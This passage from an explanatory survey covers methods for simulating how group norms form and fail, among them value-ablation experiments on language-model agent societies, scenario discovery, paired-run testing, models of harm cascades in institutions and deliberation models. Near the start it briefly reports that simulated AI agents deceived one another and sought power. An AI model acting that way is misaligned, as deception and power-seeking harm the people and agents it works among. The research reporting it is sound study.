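Zhang and colleagues used instructions to strengthen or remove one value at a time from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values. They scored each run by dividing its average population by its starting population.

When Zhang and colleagues removed benevolence or security from every agent, the population quickly collapsed. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low. Emphasising tradition also reduced the score, while removing tradition raised it. The score changed sharply when about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence, but emphasising power caused a sharp change only when about three-quarters of the agents emphasised it. They also report that agents deceived one another and sought power.

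The score measures survival, which is a narrow moral standard. A community in which half the residents exploited the other half could score well as long as nobody died. The finding about tradition may also be specific to this environment, where exploring can lead to better work.

### Whether the norms belong to the models

A sceptic could object that the experimenters supply everything at stake in such a society, so its norms may not be the models' own. CIVA is open to this objection. Its 25 residents need about 25 units a day, which is the combined capacity of its three factories, but the production formula always keeps output below capacity. Output would be only about 17 units if the factories were equally large and the residents spread out evenly among them. Zhang and colleagues therefore built scarcity into the community, although the residents' savings delay the shortage, and they also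 told the agents which values to hold. An agent that attacks its neighbours after being told to value power may just be following instructions.

The objection is weaker where the experimenters did not supply the result. Fadel and colleagues assigned the agents' opening views but balanced them, so the move to one extreme came from the models and how they interacted. Keshmirian and colleagues assigned no moral views. Their instruction to reach a consensus may explain why the agents moved together, but it does not explain the direction, since the groups could have agreed on either a higher or a lower rating.

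For safety, it may not matter much whether the norms are the agents' own. A company that deploys a team of agents also gives them goals, roles and limited resources, and the team's actions can harm people either way. The objection matters more for claims about what AI agents would value if left to themselves. To support such a claim, a researcher could vary the scarcity, instructions and rewards and see which norms still appear.

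## Searching for the conditions that lead to bad outcomes

Varying one condition at a time can miss a lot, because a model may have a dozen settings that do harm only in combination. A more systematic search has five steps:

1. Vary all the settings together, over wide ranges.
2. Run the model many times, with different random numbers.
3. Label each ending as bad or acceptable, by a standard chosen beforehand.
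4. Find the combinations of settings that produce the bad endings.
5. Disturb the bad end states to see whether they hold.

The parameter ranges need to be wide because the behaviour of some models changes abruptly. In Qiu and colleagues' model of an AI adviser with 100 users, for instance, the tipping point for lock-in is at a mutual trust of 0.1, so a modeller who tried values only up to 0.08 would never see it.

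### Running a model across its settings

*From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* (Saves, Mastio and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such a search on a model of foxes that hunt bandicoots, which are small marsupials. The model doesn't involve morality, but the method suits any simulation with settings that people could change. The model has 13 settings, such as how fast grass grows and how much of the grassland is open to hunters. Trying three values of each would give about 1.6 million combinations. Saves and colleagues instead drew 650 combinations, spread evenly over the settings' ranges, and ran each five times. Both species died out in 60% of the 3,250 runs, only the bandicoots survived in 27%, and both survived in 13%.

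The separate effects of the settings, added together, explained only 43% of the variation in the endings. Much of the rest came from how the settings combined. For example, both species usually died out if hunters could use more than 31% of the grassland and the bandicoot quota there was above 18%.

Saves and colleagues then worked out how many repeats each combination needed:

repeats = (1.96 × standard deviation of the endings / acceptable error)²

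They scored extinction as 0, survival of the bandicoots alone as 0.5 and survival of both species as 1, and accepted an error of 0.1. The number needed to stay within that error averaged about 20, four times as many as they had used.

The second round left out settings that led almost inevitably to extinction. Extinctions fell to 16% of runs, and both species survived in 58%. The animals followed the same rules as before, and only the ranges of settings had changed. The share of bad outcomes in a wide search therefore depends on which settings the modeller includes, so it is not an estimate of the chance that a real group will fail.

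Thousands of runs take little computation when each agent is a few numbers, but a lot when each agent is a language model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using simple equations to find the risky settings first, then running the language-model simulations only on those. Another option is to train a program to predict how runs will end. Saves and colleagues trained one that was right 80% of the time, where chance kept any predictor from doing better than about 90%.

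### How often a group reaches a bad state

With the settings fixed, a modeller can estimate how often a group ends in a particular state by running the model from random starting states until it is clear where each run will settle, then dividing the number of runs that reach that state by the total. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) describes this procedure.

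Suppose 60 of 200 random starts end in a bad state. The estimate is 30%, and its standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 0.032

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 24% to 36%. Halving its width would take 800 runs. The same precision takes no more runs with 10,000 agents than with ten, although each run may take longer.

Detecting rare states takes many more runs. If a group has a 1% chance of ending in disaster, there is about a 13% chance that none of 200 runs will end in one. The formula above would then give a standard error of zero, as if disaster were impossible. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) avoids this with the Agresti–Coull correction, which adds about two endings of each kind before calculating. With no disasters in 200 runs, the corrected interval extends to about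 2.3%.

The estimate also depends on how the modeller draws the starting states. Suppose a group always settles on whichever verdict starts with a majority, and one verdict is cruel. The group settles on the cruel verdict half the time if initial support for it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, but only one time in six if the range is 0 to 60%. The 95% interval does not include uncertainty about how to draw the starting states.

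Some models are so sensitive that rounding errors can change where a run ends. Schultz and colleagues found that this mattered little for a swinging pendulum, because the share of runs reaching each ending barely changed even when individual runs switched endings. In a second model, where starting points that led to different endings were closely mixed everywhere, rounding changed the estimated shares by up to 50%.

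### Finding what the bad runs have in common

Scenario discovery is the search for model settings that produce a given kind of outcome. Its usual tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016) explain step by step in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*. PRIM starts with a box that contains every run and has one dimension for each setting. It compares cutting a thin slice off the top or bottom of each setting's range, makes the cut that most concentrates the bad runs in what remains, and repeats the process on the smaller box. The method is called "patient" because each cut removes only a few runs.

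The modeller chooses one box from the resulting series. Coverage is the share of all bad runs that fall inside the box, and density is the share of runs inside the box that are bad. A box that limits fewer settings is easier to understand.

EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* works through a published example about a US renewable energy policy, in which 89 of 882 runs had unacceptably high costs.

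| Settings the box limits | Runs inside | Bad runs inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% |
| Three | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |
| Six | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |

The box with six limits contains only bad runs but misses almost half of them. The tutorial instead uses a box with three limits, all of which also appeared in each of ten repeats on resampled data. PRIM found no satisfactory second box for the 21 bad runs outside the three-limit box, so nearly a quarter of the bad runs had no simple description.

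Boxes fit badly when one setting can make up for another. Suppose two settings each range from 0 to 2, and a group fails whenever their product is above 1. A box that requires both to be above 1 contains only failures (100% density) but covers only 62% of them. Lowering both limits to 0.5 raises coverage to 100% but reduces density to 72%, so neither box matches the dangerous region exactly.

Decision trees, the main alternative to PRIM, divide the whole range of settings into boxes that never overlap. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), they often do better than PRIM on coverage and density, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis. Standard PRIM handles only two labels, such as bad and acceptable. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen adapted it to handle more than two, which would help a modeller separate premature agreement from polarisation.

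### Disturbing the end state

A group whose members have stopped changing may still be fragile. Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues tested this in *Global culture*, using Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. Each agent on a grid has a list of traits. Neighbours copy traits from each other more readily the more they already share, and neighbours with nothing in common never interact. Runs can therefore stop changing while several distinct cultures remain.

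Klemm and colleagues repeatedly changed one trait of a random agent, letting the grid settle each time. The whole grid eventually shared one culture, because a changed trait can give two neighbours something in common, and then copying starts again. But when the researchers replaced all of an agent's traits at once, the divided state survived as long as there were enough possible traits. Whether a state is stable therefore depends on the type of disturbance, which the modeller should specify.

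Even a state that is bound to break down may last a very long time. Grauwin and Jensen (2012), in *Opinion groups formation and dynamics*, studied agents who normally listen only to views close to their own, and added a small chance that distant agents influence each other anyway:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^((gap / limit − 1) / T))

The gap is the distance between two agents' views, the limit is the largest gap at which they normally influence each other, and T sets how loosely the limit applies. With any T above zero, separate camps always merge eventually. Suppose two camps are 0.5 apart and the limit is 0.1. When members of opposite camps meet, their chance of influencing each other is about 1 in 3,000 if T is 0.5 and about 1 in 9 million if T is 0.25. At the lower T, the split could outlast any real debate.

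Grauwin and Jensen also replaced agents at random with newcomers who held random views. Together, the two kinds of noise produced lasting camps over a wide range of settings, although the camps' members and average views kept changing.

In a moral debate, a disturbance might be a new argument, a member speaking out or a change in membership. If the model's rules involve chance, a group may leave a state and return to it without any outside disturbance. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) handles this by estimating the probability that the group is in the state after a given time.

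### A society that learns from its moral problems

In *Modelling Value Change*, de Wildt and van de Poel (2024) applied scenario discovery to the values of a whole society. They wanted to explore van de Poel and Kudina's theory, inspired by the philosopher John Dewey, which treats values as tools for noticing and solving moral problems. On this theory, values change when they no longer help people do this.

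The simulated society has needs, technologies that meet them, moral problems that the technologies cause, and values. Suppose it needs energy, values safety and reliability, and can use coal or nuclear power. Its values favour coal, and the more its agents use coal, the better they get at it. Coal also harms the environment. Each moral problem has a severity from 0 to 10, and a society without the relevant value doesn't notice the problem until it becomes severe. Once an agent perceives a problem, it responds in one of three ways:

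- **Value dynamism:** it makes the relevant value more important for a while.
- **Value adaptation:** it makes the value more important permanently.
- **Innovation:** it tries to create a technology that fits the society's values.

Either of the first two can introduce sustainability as a new value and make coal unacceptable. Innovation might produce wind power, which may cause other problems, such as noise. The society gradually forgets a value when the problems related to it have not occurred for some time.

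This model includes very little deliberation. Its agents have no values of their own, exchange no arguments, and choose among the three responses with fixed probabilities.

De Wildt and van de Poel varied six inputs: the probabilities of the three responses, the society's openness to change, its memory for values, and the size of the shocks to its needs. Their sampling scheme requires N × (2D + 2) runs, where D is the number of inputs and N is a sample size that the modeller picks. With N = 512, they needed 512 × (2 × 6 + 2) = 7,168 runs. Each combination of inputs was run only once, so a single bad run could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when a whole region of inputs produces bad runs.

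Societies with short memories (value memory below 20 on a scale of 0 to 100) mostly discovered problems only once these had become severe. Above 20, societies often recognised problems through values they already had, and the total severity of problems was lower.

The total severity of a society's problems over a run averaged around 600,000. De Wildt and van de Poel counted runs above 850,000 as the worst cases and used PRIM to find what they had in common. The worst runs had both large shocks (2.3 to 4, on a range of 0.5 to 4) and low openness to change (0 to 31, on a range of 0 to 100). One example of such a shock is a drought that suddenly increases the need for food.

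More open societies had fewer perceived problems at any time, but more unperceived and new ones, possibly because they kept adopting new technologies. Overall, openness reduced total severity only modestly. Openness also represents both how fast values change and how likely agents are to find new technologies, so the result doesn't show which of these protects a society from shocks.

### Moral revolutions and lock-in

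De Wildt and van de Poel define a moral revolution as a radical change in the importance of values within a short time. In their model, revolutions were more frequent when shocks were larger. Before a revolution, societies had faced 7,242 moral problems on average, compared with 5,549 overall, and typically had fewer values than usual, often only two. The link with moral problems is not very surprising, because the model's rules make a value more important as the corresponding problems get worse.

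In this model, lock-in is the continued use of a morally unacceptable technology. De Wildt and van de Poel expected it to occur when values changed and innovation was low, but the simulation runs did not confirm this and showed three patterns instead.

| Lock-ins | Innovation | Value dynamism | Value adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few short ones | High | High | Low |
| Several larger ones | High | Low | High |
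| Many short ones | Low | High | Low |

The larger lock-ins occurred even though innovation was high. De Wildt and van de Poel explain that after a permanent change in values, a society may wait a long time for a technology that fits its new values. A temporary change can end a lock-in quickly, but if the society keeps using the same technologies, the same lock-in returns when its values revert.

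Many of these episodes are too brief to count as lock-in, in the stricter sense of a state that is very hard to reverse. The definition also depends on the society's own values. A society that has forgotten about sustainability can burn coal without being locked in, because it no longer finds coal unacceptable. A modeller who counted only lock-ins would miss such failures.

The model cannot produce the classic form of lock-in, where people stick with a worse technology although a better one is available, because its agents always prefer an acceptable technology to an unacceptable one. De Wildt and van de Poel also did not test which events push a society into or out of lock-in, leaving that to future work.

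### Why reproducing a phenomenon is weak evidence

De Wildt and van de Poel conclude that the theory is promising because the model broadly reproduced the phenomena they were looking for. They add that this does not show the theory is true. They did not compare the model with real-world data, and other theories of value change might reproduce the same phenomena. They also found it hard to tell whether a result came from the theory or from the extra assumptions they needed to write the program.

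The choice of phenomena weakens the test further. De Wildt and van de Poel began with a longer list and dropped value plurality and moral progress, which would have required a different model. They added the stability of values only after noticing that values could disappear from their simulated society, which they considered undesirable, so that finding is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

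The model also gives everyone in a society the same values, so it leaves out the dissenters who, in some theories of moral revolution, notice a problem before the majority does. The code is public on CoMSES Net as *Modelling value change; An exploratory approach*, so another modeller could give members of the same society different values and check whether low openness and large shocks still produce the worst results.

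## Testing institutional changes

Once a search has found conditions that lead to bad outcomes, a modeller can test changes that might prevent them, such as a secret ballot or a limit on the number of AI members. The basic test compares runs with and without the change, but it can easily mislead because two runs may also differ by chance.

### Running the same group with and without the change

Suppose 30% of a committee model's runs end badly, purely by chance. If a modeller adds a devil's advocate to just the committees that ended badly and reruns them with new random numbers, about 70% will now end well, even if the devil's advocate has no effect. A fairer test is to run every committee, including those that did well, with and without a devil's advocate, using the same starting views and random numbers.

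Giving both runs the same seed, the starting value from which a program generates its random numbers, isn't enough to keep those numbers matched. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. Most of the disease models they discuss draw every random number from a single sequence. If a deliberation model does the same and the devil's advocate uses one extra number to choose whom to challenge, everyone after that gets a number meant for somebody else, and the two runs differ for reasons unrelated to the change. Klein and colleagues instead give each type of decision its own sequence and match the draws by agent and time step. Ben's draw in round 12 is then the same in both runs, whatever the others have done.

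The benefit follows from the formula for the variance of a difference:

variance of the difference = variance with the change + variance without it − 2 × covariance

Suppose a harm score has a variance of 100 in both sets of runs. If the paired runs are uncorrelated, the difference between their scores has a variance of 200. If their correlation is 0.9, the covariance is 90 and the variance of the difference falls to 20, so a tenth as many runs give the same precision.

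In one of Klein and colleagues' simulations, a programme to prevent HIV appeared to cause infections in a significant number of paired runs that shared only a seed. When the random numbers were fully matched, very few pairs showed this. Those cases could be real, since a programme that changes who infects whom can by chance lead to infections that would not otherwise have happened. Matching helps most when the change is small. It cut the number of runs needed more than tenfold for a vaccine that reached 5% of people, but by only about 20% at 90% coverage.

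The modeller should also score both sets of runs by every standard chosen in advance, and look for side effects. A change that made everyone speak frankly about the harsh punishment would close the gap between private and public views but reduce agreement. The average score can improve even when the change has hurt one group. If the modeller scores the runs too early, a change that only delays a problem can appear to prevent it, as with the methods that delayed the loss of diversity among AI agents by about one round.

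### When harmful conduct can spread

A modeller can prove the effects of some changes without running a simulation. Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, study how harmful conduct, such as discriminatory lending or excessive force by police, spreads among people who are not inclined to harm anyone. In their model, each member of an institution joins in when the total pressure on them reaches their threshold. Part of this is standing pressure, which comes from rules, incentives and hierarchy and does not depend on what colleagues do. The rest comes from colleagues who are already engaging in the conduct, some of whom have more influence than others.

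A member's margin is their threshold for joining the harmful conduct minus the standing pressure on them. Everyone's margin is positive, so nobody starts unprompted. Then a shock, such as a directive from superiors, pushes a few people into the conduct. Others join as soon as the pressure from active colleagues reaches their margin, and nobody who starts later stops.

Harris and Topaz prove that no group of up to k people can draw in anyone else if and only if, for every member,

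sum of the k strongest peer influences on the member < the member's margin

The left-hand side is the most pressure that k people can put on that member. If it is below the margin for every member, nobody joins in the first round, so the second round starts from the same state and nobody ever joins. If it reaches some member's margin, a shock that hits exactly the k colleagues who put the most pressure on that member will make them join.

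Suppose Ben is a police officer with a threshold of 1.0, and the standing pressure on him is 0.4, leaving a margin of 0.6. Three colleagues influence him, with weights of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1. He holds out against any two of them, who can exert at most 0.55, but joins in under pressure from all three, who exert 0.65. If the department cuts the standing pressure on him by 0.1, perhaps by dropping an arrest quota, his margin rises to 0.7 and he can withstand all three.

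Colleagues' misconduct can also protect Ben. If misconduct by the colleague with a weight of 0.25 triggers inspections that take 0.15 off the pressure on Ben, that colleague's net influence is 0.1, and the three colleagues together can exert a pressure of only 0.5. If the inspections took off 0.4, the net influence would be −0.15, but it would count as zero because the worst possible shock would leave that colleague out.

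The condition is strict, since it counts even one extra person joining in as a failure. An institution that fails the condition might lose one more member or all of them, and it takes a simulation to find out which. The assumption that nobody is inclined to harm is also debatable. Harris and Topaz cite an experiment in which 22 of 24 infants aged 18 months spontaneously helped an adult, but they acknowledge that such evidence doesn't prove the assumption for any real institution.

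### The cheapest repair and its side effects

An institution that fails the condition can reduce standing pressure or weaken the influence of some members on others. To withstand all three colleagues, Ben needs a cut of more than 0.05 in standing pressure. There is no smallest number above 0.05, so there is strictly no cheapest repair. Harris and Topaz solve this by adding a safety buffer:

cut in standing pressure = worst-case peer pressure − margin + buffer

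With a buffer of 0.05, the standing pressure on Ben must fall by 0.65 − 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.10. Weakening his colleagues' influence by 0.10 would also work. If removing standing pressure costs 2 per unit and weakening influence costs 5, the first change would cost 0.20 and the second 0.50.

As long as each further unit of repair costs at least as much as the one before, finding the cheapest repair is a convex problem. Any solution that no small adjustment can improve is then the best one overall, so standard software can find it. The software can also work out each member's repair separately. All-or-nothing changes, such as reassigning an employee, may be much harder to optimise under a shared budget.

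The cheapest repair may leave the institution unable to do its job, because members who ignore one another can't coordinate. Suppose each member must be responsive to some set of at most r colleagues, whose combined influence on that member is at least L. Whatever the network looks like, the k strongest influences on each member then add up to at least

L × k / r if k is less than r, and L otherwise

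If L is 0.8 and r is 2, one colleague can put at least 0.4 of pressure on Ben and two can put at least 0.8, so his original margin of 0.6 doesn't protect him against two. Spreading the same influence evenly over four colleagues, at 0.2 each, protects him against any two (0.4) but not against three (0.6). Harris and Topaz prove that some network meets both requirements if and only if this unavoidable pressure is below the smallest margin in the institution.

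The same standard can therefore be safe for one group and unsafe for another. Suppose the unavoidable pressure is 0.4. If every senior officer has a margin of at least 0.6, at least one network protects them all, but no network can protect a junior officer with a margin of 0.3. To protect that officer, the department would have to reduce the standing pressure on junior officers or require less coordination from them.

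These goals conflict because the model uses the same influence for coordination and for harm. If officers could follow a colleague's lead on patrol routes but ignore that colleague's brutality, the institution could have both coordination and safety.

### Mixing a vulnerable group with a resistant one

Harris and Topaz also analyse a large institution with two groups. Each group has an instability number, which is high if its members influence others strongly and many of them have margins close to zero. If this number is above 1, a small outbreak of harmful conduct in an isolated group will grow, much as an epidemic grows when its reproduction number is above 1.

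Suppose the numbers are 0.6 and 1.3, so only the second group is unstable by itself. If each group directs half of its influence at its own members and half at the other group, the institution's overall number is 0.95, and small outbreaks die out. If 80% of influence stays within each group, the overall number is 1.09, and outbreaks grow. With a and b as the two groups' numbers, the tipping point is

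share of influence within groups = (1 − ab) / (a + b − 2ab)

which is 0.22 / 0.34, or about 65%. The formula holds when one group's number is above 1, the other's is below 1 and their average is below 1. Under those conditions, every increase in homophily makes the institution less stable.

Mixing is less clearly good when the average is above 1. Take numbers of 0.9 and 1.3 (this example is not one of Harris and Topaz's), two groups of the same size and influence, and the distribution of margins that they use in their own examples. After a small outbreak, the share of people engaging in harmful conduct settles at these levels:

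| | First group | Second group | Whole institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups fully separate | 0% | 42% | 21% |
| Groups fully mixed | 14% | 20% | 17% |

Mixing the groups reduces the total amount of the conduct but spreads it to a group that would otherwise have avoided it. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the modeller cares only about the total.

The modeller must decide which conduct counts as harmful, although the model doesn't require a correct answer to a moral question. The model also leaves out the people the conduct hurts and assumes that nobody reforms. Harris and Topaz think the main obstacle to using their results is measuring thresholds, pressures and influence in real institutions.

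### Sending representatives

Another possible change is to let small groups debate first and then send representatives to a second debate. German planning cells, in which citizens discuss a policy in parallel groups and pass on their recommendations, work roughly like this. *The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation* (Berger, Singer and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with one large debate.

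The model contains 500 reasons, each with a positive or negative number for how strongly it supports or opposes a proposal. The correct answer is the sign of the total. Each of the 169 agents starts with seven random reasons, and the two debate arrangements being compared start with identical copies of these agents. In the full debate, one agent at a time shares a random reason with everyone. In the other arrangement, 13 groups debate separately for half the time. Each group then gets a newly created representative, who collects seven reasons by asking random members for the strongest reason the representative hasn't heard yet. The 13 representatives debate for the remaining time.

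When agents remembered everything, representatives were about 4% more accurate than the full debate after five rounds, but the full debate was about 6% more accurate after 1,000. Representatives start with strong reasons, which helps when time is short. Given enough time, the full debate benefits from weaker reasons that the representatives never hear. When a few reasons accounted for most of the total weight, the full debate did not overtake the representatives within 1,000 rounds.

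Representatives also did better when agents could hold only seven reasons and preferred to forget those that contradicted their current view. After 1,000 rounds they were ahead by 0.7–4.8%, depending on how much the reasons varied in strength, though the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance. Agents in both arrangements usually got stuck within ten rounds. Handing over to representatives reshuffled the reasons and restarted the debate.

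Berger and colleagues also report that representatives do better when the evidence is nearly balanced, but the effect is small. The balance of the evidence and the spread in its strength together explained 0.4% of the variation between runs.

These representatives have no interests of their own and never distort what they hear. The agents also agree on which side each reason supports and how strongly. But in a debate about the death penalty, people might weigh the comfort of victims' families differently, so the reasons would have no single total weight. A representative who passed on only the strongest reasons might then drop one that mattered greatly to a minority.

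### How the voting rule changes the value of debate

Whether debate improves a decision also depends on how the group combines its members' judgements afterwards. Suppose 11 people must answer a factual question. Ten each have a 60% chance of being right, one expert has a 70% chance, and their errors are independent. They can vote straight away, or first hold a discussion in which everyone adopts the expert's answer. The table shows how often the group is right in each case.

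| How the group decides | No discussion | After everyone adopts the expert's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 77% | 70% |
| One member, chosen at random, decides | 61% | 70% |

The discussion makes the average member more accurate, but it makes the majority vote less accurate. All 11 members end up giving the same answer, so members who are right can no longer outvote those who are wrong. If a random member decides instead, the others can't outvote that member's errors even without the discussion, so the discussion helps.

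Siebe (2024), in *The interdependence of social deliberation and judgment aggregation*, uses two models to show that the best way for a group to deliberate and the best way to combine its members' judgements depend on each other. In both models, deliberation can make individuals more competent but the group less competent.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds*, find, however, that deliberating before a vote generally improves majority decisions, with four systematic exceptions. They recommend discussions in which people share a lot and no evidence gets special treatment, though some people may have more say than others.

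*Introduction* (Cozic and Roy, 2024), an overview of a journal issue on the subject, describes related findings. In one model, a group could be as accurate as possible only by limiting its members' influence on one another. In a field study about the value of ecosystems, discussion before the vote affected a points-based rule more than a rule based on the median vote. In laboratory experiments, people could reach better outcomes by voting repeatedly on several linked questions and adjusting their votes as they went. Repeated voting might therefore help the council that rejects two reforms when it votes on them separately, although adopting both would be best.

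Siebe's models, like those of Dietrich and Spiekermann, assume that the question has a correct answer. Without that assumption, a modeller can still test whether deliberation makes votes less independent, but not whether it makes the group more competent.

### Separating deliberation from competition

A much larger change would be to stop wealth and power from deciding which values win. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano contrasts deliberation, such as learning, talking and working out what we want, with competition, such as making money, campaigning and fighting wars. Competition pushes people towards views that help them win, and Christiano expects it to accelerate as AI systems compete on their behalf.

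People could agree to pause competition while they deliberate, but that would mean halting any economic growth that might give one side an advantage. Christiano suggests handing competition over to AI systems instead. Each person's AI would earn money and protect them while they took their time deciding what they wanted. They could then tell the AI how to use the resources it had acquired. This requires AI systems that reliably do what their users intend and can shield them from the competition.

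In the averaging model, if wealth gave Carl a weight of 0.6 and left Anna and Ben with 0.2 each, the three would agree on 0.68 instead of the 0.53 they reach with equal weights. Decoupling wealth from influence would remove that difference, though 0.53 could still be wrong.

Christiano points out several difficulties. Persuasion belongs to both activities, because people learn from talking to each other but can also manipulate each other. Two people might have agreed to treat each other with respect while neither knew who would end up more powerful, but they lose the chance to make that bargain once one of them has won. Competition also limits errors in people's reasoning, since communities that make serious factual errors tend to lose out.

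In comments on the post, Wei Dai is more worried about losing that check. Dai suggests that today's standards of reasoning spread largely because societies that adopted them won wars or became richer, and that without such pressure the standards may drift at random, as clothing fashions do. Much of what people say and think also serves to show off intelligence or loyalty. If AI systems take over the competition for status and wealth, it is unclear what would motivate people to deliberate.

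Dai thinks bad deliberation could easily reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guesses the reduction is about 20%, half of it from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid. He sees little evidence that standards of reasoning would decline permanently. Christiano thinks the main danger is that people will lock in a poor view before they have had time to reconsider it, and that limits on some kinds of binding commitment might help.

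Neither estimate comes from a model. A simulation could compare groups in which wealth does and doesn't affect influence, but testing Dai's worry would also require rules for how standards of reasoning drift and how competition corrects them.

### Comparing the levers

The table compares six things an institution might change, using results from this section and earlier models.

| Lever | Where it helped | Where it did harm or fell short | What counted as better |
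|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | When everyone saw everyone, a few believers could not impose an unpopular norm. | Several language models conformed more when others could see their votes. | Less conformity to views that people or models privately reject |
| Mixing | In Harris and Topaz's model, a resistant group can stabilise a vulnerable one. | If the average instability is above 1, harm spreads to the resistant group. | Less harmful conduct |
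| Representation | Berger and colleagues found gains in short debates and among forgetful agents. | It lost useful evidence in long debates among agents who remembered everything. | More correct answers |
| Voting rule | Majority voting can cancel out independent errors. | It does this less well after people copy one another. | More correct answers |
| Trust in AI | Lower trust can keep a group below the lock-in threshold. | Very low trust wastes the evidence that an AI gathers from other users. | More correct answers |
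| Number of AI members | Three in a group of 24 slightly increased agreement. | Eight reduced it, and with 18 people went along with descriptions they liked less. | More agreement |

The table doesn't rank the levers, because the models use different standards. Levers can interact, as the voting example shows, so a modeller should test them both separately and together.

Models can support different conclusions about the same institutional change. Stein's (2021) dissertation on collective decisions describes a simulation in which homophily can improve the decisions of diverse teams. This doesn't contradict Harris and Topaz, whose model measures the spread of harmful conduct rather than the quality of a team's decisions, but it means that "more mixing" is poor general advice.

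### Why wider connections help in some models and harm in others

In some models, connecting people more widely can stop an unpopular norm, but in others it can spread harm or cause people to count the same evidence repeatedly. Much of this difference comes from what the models assume an extra contact does.

In the Emperor's Dilemma, the pressure to obey depends on the share of an agent's neighbours who enforce the rule, so each new neighbour who doesn't enforce it weakens the pressure from those who do. In Harris and Topaz's model of individual members, influences add up, so a new colleague never weakens the influence of the others.

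Suppose Ben has a margin of 0.6 and three colleagues who can together exert an influence of 0.65 on him. He then gains seven well-behaved colleagues. If influences add up, the original three can still draw him in. If he instead divides the same total influence of 0.65 equally among all ten, any three can exert only 0.195, and he can withstand the influence of nine. Mixing can stabilise an institution in Harris and Topaz's two-group model because that model also divides a fixed amount of influence.

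Trust adds up in the lock-in model too, so each new user who trusts the AI, and whom the AI trusts, brings the group closer to the lock-in threshold.

Even when people respond to the share of their contacts who have adopted a behaviour, adding links to a sparse network can first make cascades possible and then prevent them. Harris and Topaz describe earlier work on random networks in which one person can set off a huge cascade only within a certain range of connectivity. The behaviour can't spread if there are too few links, and if there are too many, one person is too small a share of anyone's contacts to change their behaviour.

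A modeller who doesn't know whether people respond to the number or the share of their contacts who are active should test wider connections under both assumptions. Where a norm survives because people misjudge one another's views, publishing the results of an anonymous survey may avoid this problem. It shows people what the whole group privately thinks without giving them new colleagues to copy.

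## Checking a model against real people

More simulation won't show whether people respond to the number or the share of their contacts who hold a view, or whether they follow any of the other rules in these models. Those questions need evidence from people. A modeller can compare a model with people at three levels: how individuals change their minds, how views end up spread across a population, and what happens when people talk. A model that matches people at one level may not match them at another.

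### How people treat arguments against their own view

In most argument-communication models, agents are equally open to every argument, whatever they already think. Sven Banisch and Hawal Shamon tested that assumption in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, using a 2017 online experiment with 1,078 people in Germany. Participants reported their attitudes to six ways of generating electricity, such as coal and wind, on a nine-point scale. Each person then read seven arguments for one of the technologies and seven against it, rated how persuasive each argument was, and reported their attitudes again.

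Most supporters and most opponents of a technology found the arguments for their own side more persuasive. The gap was widest among people with extreme attitudes.

To find out how much this bias affects people's attitudes, Banisch and Shamon built it into a model. Views work as in the death penalty example, but with four arguments on each side, so they run from −4 to +4. An agent's chance of accepting a new argument is

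1 / (1 + e^(−β × fit))

where fit equals the agent's view if the argument is for the technology, and minus that view if the argument is against it. The number β is the strength of the bias. If β is 0, every argument has an even chance.

Suppose Ben's opinion is at +2 because he accepts three arguments for wind power and one against. If he reads all eight arguments, only four are new to him, and three of those are against wind power.

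| β | Chance that he accepts the new argument for | Chance that he accepts each new argument against | Expected change in his view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% | −0.08 |
| 0.8 | 83% | 17% | +0.33 |

The same balanced set of arguments can therefore make people more moderate or more extreme. People move towards the middle on average when β is below 0.5, but those with mild views move away from it when β is above 0.5. Banisch and Shamon suggest that this is why earlier experiments with balanced arguments gave conflicting results.

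Across all participants, a β of about 0.5 best fitted the changes in attitude, and an unbiased model fitted clearly worse. The best value was about 0.3 for gas and biomass and about 0.6 for coal, wind and solar power. Banisch and Shamon speculate that people's beliefs about gas and biomass are less settled because the public debate about them is newer.

When 100 simulated agents exchanged arguments with no bias, they took about 5,000 rounds on average to agree. With a bias level (β) of 0.25 or more, they took fewer than 500, but nearly every group ended up unanimous at −4 or +4. At 0.5 or more, two opposing camps could form before one won. Above 0.8 they always formed, and above 1 they lasted for thousands of rounds. When agents at opposite extremes also refused to talk to each other, camps formed at lower levels of bias and became permanent.

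The measured values of 0.3 to 0.6 are therefore high enough to push a simulated group to an extreme. The group ends up at one extreme or the other by chance, because the arguments on the two sides are equally strong. Real groups may behave differently. The participants were volunteers answering questions about power stations, and people may be more biased about abortion or the death penalty. A modeller would have to measure that bias separately.

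### From one person's bias to a population's opinions

A rule that fits individuals may still produce the wrong spread of opinion once agents interact. Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, checked this using data from the same participants. They added a source of balanced news, so that an agent sometimes heard a random argument from outside instead of one from another agent. They ran each of 936 combinations of bias and news 25 times and compared the results with the opinions participants held about the six technologies before reading any arguments.

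For each technology, at least one combination matched the survey almost perfectly. As before, the best values of β were moderate, and they were lowest for gas and biomass. The agreement between the two estimates is stronger evidence than either fit alone, because one came from changes of mind within a single session and the other from opinions people already held.

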